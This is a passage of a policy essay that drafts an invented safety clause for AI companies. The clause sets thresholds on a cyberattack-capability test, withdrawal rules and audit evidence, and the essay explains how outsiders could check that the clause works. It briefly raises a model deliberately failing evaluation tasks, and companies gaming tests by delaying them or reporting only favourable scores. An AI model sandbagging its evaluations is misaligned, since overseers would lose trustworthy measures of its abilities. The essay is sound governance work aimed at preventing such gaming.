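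Exceptions should be narrow, public and temporary. The invented company allows one for organisations that defend essential services, because they can use the model to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. It makes no exception for what a rival does, so its clause is harder to keep than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A company that could not keep such a clause in a close race should say so in advance.

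### The finished clause

This example is invented, and no company has adopted it.

> 1. **Purpose.** This limit exists to keep our models from helping anyone shut down a hospital, power grid or water supply.
> 2. **Test.** Every month, and before each release, an outside evaluator tests the newest version of each leading model on 100 separate simulated networks. The evaluator switches off the safeguards, allows 100 million tokens per network and has access to the model's internals. The model succeeds on a network if it takes control of the main servers without human help. Every completed test counts.
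> 3. **Alert.** If a model succeeds on 15 or more networks, we start building the safeguards within seven days and finish within four months.
> 4. **Limit.** If a model succeeds on 40 or more networks, we withdraw it from all customers and disconnect it from the internet within 24 hours. We do the same if a test is more than seven days late, or if the evaluator cannot rule out that the model failed tasks on purpose.
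> 5. **Lifting the limit.** The restrictions end when outside testers have tried for 20 working days to obtain a working attack from the protected model and failed, and the board's safety committee has approved. If the restrictions applied only because a test was late, they end when a test is completed with a score below 40.
> 6. **Decision.** Either the head of safety or the evaluator can declare that paragraph 4 applies, and the chief executive cannot overrule them.
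> 7. **Exception.** The safety committee may let up to 50 organisations that defend essential services use the model under monitoring, for 90 days at a time. We publish each approval within seven days. A competitor's conduct is not grounds for an exception.
> 8. **Unlisted dangers.** Staff may cite paragraph 1 to extend this limit to a danger the test does not cover, but never to relax it.
> 9. **Review.** We review this clause every six months, and within 14 days if scores rise by more than 5 points in a month. A looser limit does not apply to any model we have already tested.

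Paragraph 4 treats a late test like a bad result, so the company can't use the easiest form of gaming, which is to delay the test. The rule that every completed test counts prevents the company from running several tests and reporting only the lowest score. If it could do that with three independent tests, its chance of getting a 45 percent model under the trigger would rise from 13 to about 35 percent.

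The evaluator still has to decide which servers are the "main" ones and what would rule out deliberate failure, and people could dispute those decisions. The 20 days of attacks in paragraph 5 show only that one team failed, and criminals will have longer. The simulated networks may also be easier to attack than real ones, which have staff watching for intruders. But a company that kept selling a model after it scored 46 would plainly have broken the clause, whereas nobody could have shown that the company had failed to "act responsibly".

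### How an outsider could tell whether it worked

To find out whether the clause changed the company's conduct, an outsider needs records the company made at the time and some idea of what it would have done without the clause.

| Evidence | What would suggest that the clause mattered | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated decisions | Safeguard work began within days of an alert | The company had already planned the work |
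| Delays | A release came later than a date lodged with the evaluator before the test | Technical faults or a shortage of computing power |
| Spending | Staff and computing moved to safeguards after the alert | A recent accident or pressure from customers |
| Refusals | The committee turned down a release or a request for an exception | The product was weak anyway |
| Audits | An outsider repeated the test and got a similar score | The company chose a friendly auditor |

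Dates are the easiest of these to publish. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy and safety plans. In the entry for 2 April 2026, the company reported that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. An outsider can check such entries against the original plan, but meeting these goals does not show that the company treated any model differently.

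Delays are better evidence because they cost money, but only if somebody knows the original release date. OpenAI did not publish one for Astra. A company could give its planned dates to an evaluator in confidence and disclose them after the release.

The quality of an audit is limited by the auditor's access. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording who carried out an evaluation, what access they had, whether anyone managed conflicts of interest and which materials others can inspect. For restricted releases, Anterola and colleagues also propose that auditors measure how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get around monitoring and how well the company protects accounts and the model from theft. Few companies promise much checking of this sort, even by their own staff. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored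 zero for involving internal auditors, although some may do more than their documents say.

The hardest part is separating the clause's effect from everything else that makes a company careful. One good way is to use a numerical trigger and compare models just below and just above it. If the trigger is 40, models that score 38 and 42 have almost the same ability, and news, customers and rivals should affect them in much the same way. If the company sells the first and withdraws the second, the clause is the likely reason. If it treats them alike, the clause probably made no difference. Scores that cluster at 38 and 39, with almost none at 40 or 41, would suggest that somebody is adjusting the models or the tests.

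One company tests too few models to make this comparison convincing. If several companies used the same test and published every score, they could supply enough cases within a few years. This is a practical argument for the common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose.
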